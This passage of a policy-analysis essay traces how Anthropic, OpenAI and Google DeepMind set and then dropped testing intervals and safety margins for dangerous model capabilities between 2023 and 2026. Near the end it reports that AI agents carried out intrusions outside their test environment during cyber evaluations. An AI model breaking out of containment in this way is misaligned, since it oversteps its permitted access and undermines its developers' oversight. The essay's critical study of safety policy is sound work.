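Anthropic published the most detailed rule in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, even during a training run, and every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. In a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic described this as testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve".

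Effective compute is roughly the computation that a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. Anthropic planned to track it through measures such as the loss. If a new technique lets a model reach a loss that would previously have taken four times as much computation, its effective compute is four times the computation actually used.

Testing takes time, and developers train models in separate sizes, so a model might cross a danger threshold between tests. Anthropic therefore added a safety margin, aiming for its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the threshold. A model just below the trigger at one test could have up to four times the trigger's effective compute at the next. That would leave a factor of 1.5 before the danger threshold, so training could continue during testing.

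A footnote in a later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an example that helps convert these factors into time. If computation and training efficiency each grow threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, it grows fourfold in 7.6 months and sixfold in 9.8 months, so the remaining factor of 1.5 takes about 2.2 months.

The margin works only if a dangerous ability shows some sign in models with at most a sixth of the computation at which it becomes dangerous. An ability of the kind Wei described, which can't be predicted even from models with half the computation, could become dangerous between two tests, and the margin wouldn't help. Anthropic thus treated abilities as uncertain enough to need regular tests but gradual enough for an early test to give warning. On the page that defines the interval, it links to both Ganguli and colleagues'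 paper on surprising abilities and the 2020 study that set out scaling laws for loss.

Anthropic also said how it would respond to its own mistakes. If a test triggered far too early, the company would write a new one before it resumed training. If a model turned out to have crossed a danger threshold during training, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights, investigate, and change the policy, for example by testing more often. It did not promise to test less often after accurate forecasts. It did plan to forecast a model's capabilities before each training run, but only to inform people such as its executives and board. It expected that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling, so testing frequency would depend on the stakes as well as the uncertainty.

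In December 2023, OpenAI chose a shorter interval, promising to evaluate frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training. The blogger thezvi quotes this promise in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* and warns that developers might fail to anticipate progress in the most dangerous cases, where it is discontinuous, and could come to treat the requirements as boxes to tick. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* assigns one team to forecast, evaluate and monitor risks. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

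With effective compute growing ninefold a year, the three companies' testing intervals come to about four, eight and ten months. All three could draw on the same published research. Anthropic explains why it wanted an interval but not why it chose a factor of four. The companies probably based their figures more on what testers could manage than on how far ahead anyone could forecast.

### Six months instead of three

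Anthropic first relaxed its rule in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required a full assessment if a model's effective compute had grown fourfold since the last one, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A model below both limits needed no further testing. Anthropic kept the fourfold figure, doubled the calendar interval and removed the sixfold margin.

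In its list of changes, Anthropic justified the longer interval by explaining that a three-month cycle had forced teams to put "frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". It did not claim that forecasts had become good enough to justify a longer wait. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that its then most recent tests finished three days late and that some left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that the new rule was weaker than the old one, and that Anthropic should have committed to a full assessment at least every six months.

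Anthropic did cite predictability when explaining why it had stopped specifying any margin. It wrote that the science of evaluation was not yet mature enough for "confident predictions about the precise buffer" between a model and a threshold. This reverses the 2023 argument of Anderljung and colleagues, who treated uncertainty as a reason for caution. By their reasoning, a developer who cannot estimate the margin should want a larger one or more frequent tests.

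This is defensible, because a sixfold margin that nobody can verify gives false comfort, and Anthropic dealt with the uncertainty elsewhere in the policy. From October 2024, it had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Buhl and colleagues argued for similar flexibility that year. They wrote that highly specific promises may be inappropriate for poorly understood future systems, and that a developer can instead argue for an outcome, such as safeguards strong enough to prevent unacceptable risk.

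Anthropic comes closest to the metric critique in its first-year review, where it treats smooth progress as a reason to worry less. It admits that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one field around the sixfold margin and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It believed this posed minimal risk because capabilities were then improving "more smoothly with scale", though numerical predictions might become necessary later. But Anthropic was excusing a requirement it had already missed, and it cited no evidence that progress was smooth and no forecast that had come true.

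### The end of the compute trigger

Anthropic kept its fourfold trigger until February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no testing interval in effective compute. Instead, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If it released a model that it judged significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it would also publish a discussion of how that model changed the analysis. Anthropic did not quantify "significantly" or give a reason in the policy for dropping the trigger.

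Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite as a whole was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic adds that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, but it was sometimes still unsure whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold. In those cases it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

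That uncertainty is about whether tests can show that a finished model has a dangerous ability, whereas the 2022 claim was that nobody can foresee the ability from smaller models. Running an inconclusive test at every fourfold increase won't make it conclusive. Dropping the interval may have been a sensible response to weak tests, but it is little evidence about whether abilities can be forecast.

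Google DeepMind and OpenAI had dropped their numerical testing intervals a year earlier. In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold interval with an intention to test its most powerful models regularly. It added that it might test more often, or make its tests trigger earlier, if the rate of progress suggested that its safety margin was no longer adequate. Of the provisions in the later policies, this comes closest to a rule that makes testing stricter after a surprise, although Google DeepMind says only that it may make these changes.

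OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has no compute interval either. OpenAI applies it to any new deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Judging that chance requires a forecast, so a developer that confidently expects a model to be harmless could test it less. OpenAI does not say how good the forecast has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework also does not discuss its capability tests in detail.

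| Policy | Compute interval | Time interval | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold | Three months | Sixfold |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Twofold | None | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold | Three months of fine-tuning progress | No figure |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold | Six months of accumulated improvements | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | None | "Regularly" | No figure, but adjustable |
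| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | None | No figure |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | A Risk Report every three to six months | No figure |

Anthropic did make a forecast part of one rule in 2026. Under the July version of its policy, a model can reach the threshold for automating AI research in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second requires that overall capabilities improve, or that Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as both the rate it would otherwise predict and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth a year, because two years of progress fit into one.

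Under this rule, a large enough departure from a predicted trend can trigger extra requirements, such as outside review. But the trend is in overall capability, which Ganguli and colleagues already considered predictable in 2022. Such a departure also does not change how often Anthropic tests.

### Lighter tests under the European code

European law still uses a compute threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate and reduce those risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice the EU published in July 2025, which includes a chapter on safety and security.

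The chapter does require forecasts. A company that signs must estimate when it will develop a model in a higher risk tier than any it already has, and justify the estimate. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and forecasts made with other companies.

The chapter also allows lighter testing in two situations. Between full assessments, a company can run simpler evaluations, such as automated ones, at trigger points it defines by time, training computation, stage of development or similar measures. It can also do without independent outside evaluators for a new model that it classifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To classify a model this way, the company must show that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk.

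This second exemption is the clearest case of a rule that loosens when a model is predictable. But it covers only models no more capable than their predecessors, and nobody in the dispute over emergence doubted that the abilities of such models can be predicted fairly reliably. A developer that has accurately forecast the abilities of several larger models in a row gets no exemption for the next one. The required forecasts help companies and regulators plan, but they don't reduce the amount of testing.

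### Cost, competition, law and new training methods

The work that testing takes is the best-documented explanation for the 2024 change, since Anthropic gave it as the reason and had just missed its own deadline. It explains the 2026 change less well, because publishing a detailed Risk Report every three to six months has not obviously saved the company's staff much work.

Competition explains the weaker promises about safeguards better than it explains the missing testing intervals. Anthropic no longer commits to meeting its own recommendations for the industry regardless of what its rivals do. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of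 severe harm. Neither statement covers how often to test. Competition could still have influenced the intervals, because testing less often saves time, and a company would have little reason to disclose that motive.

If anything, the law would have encouraged companies to keep counting computation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, depends on the legal compute thresholds, while its separate Preparedness Framework does not. Anthropic also deals with legal definitions in separate documents. The law may have made the voluntary numbers seem less necessary, but this doesn't explain why the companies removed them.

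Changes in how developers train models are a more promising explanation. Caputo argues that regulators could roughly anticipate what a new model would bring as long as progress came from larger pre-training runs, because scaling laws connect the inputs to the results. He thinks rules based on training computation might miss the source of new abilities as developers turn to reasoning models, which use more computation while they answer. All three companies dropped their compute intervals within about a year of each other, after the first reasoning models came out.

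In 2024 Anthropic measured effective compute by the performance of pre-trained models. It had no metric for the effect of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, so it tracked those by the number of months that had passed. The fourfold trigger therefore covered less of the progress as more of it came from those improvements. That would have been a good reason to change the trigger, though Anthropic does not give it as its reason.

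If this explanation is right, evidence about predictability did affect the companies' rules, but not in the way the 2023 argument would lead us to expect. Developers had lost one of their better predictors, so by the reasoning in Anderljung and colleagues' white paper, they should have tested more often or found another measure for setting the interval between tests. Google DeepMind's promise to adjust its tests if progress sped up is a modest step in that direction.

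### After the surprises of 2026

The break in cyber capability that began with Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a clearer case, because its date and field are known. Anthropic revised its policy three times between late April and 8 July. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and rewrote its thresholds for novel chemical and biological weapons and for automated research.

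None of these revisions restored a testing interval or added a threshold for cyberattacks. In 2024 Anthropic had said that cyber operations needed further study and might need stronger safeguards. The July 2026 policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. The surprise did lead Anthropic to offer Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A defender of the policy could fairly say that the existing tests had worked, because they revealed the model's hacking ability before any general release. On this view, the surprise gave Anthropic a reason to restrict the model but not necessarily to test more often.

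A company's own use of a model can also be risky, because its staff and AI agents may rely on the model long before the public can use it. Under the July policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. This rule does not require a test before internal use begins, but Anthropic had already held a 24-hour review before wide internal use of Mythos Preview.

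The July rules on outside scrutiny are also limited. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and its public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess Anthropic's evidence and reasoning but do not have to test the model. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews.

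Later that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' intrusions during cyber evaluations, too late to explain anything in the July policy. The incidents are also poor evidence about forecasting, because the companies had failed to keep the agents inside the test environment. After such an incident, a developer needs better isolation, closer monitoring and more outside scrutiny, even if its forecasters had predicted exactly what the agents could do. Stricter rules on internal use would therefore be a reasonable response whether or not capabilities are predictable.

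No company said in these revisions that it was testing less often because its forecasts had come true, or more often because a model had surprised it. Anthropic's remark about smooth progress in 2024 is the only case where a company cited evidence on predictability to excuse a looser practice. When Anthropic removed its safety margin, it cited its inability to predict. Published policies are an incomplete record, since a company can test more often than it promises, and OpenAI and Anthropic clearly changed how they handled particular models after seeing test results. But now that the compute intervals are gone, their policies set few testing intervals that they could lengthen after accurate forecasts or shorten after a surprise.
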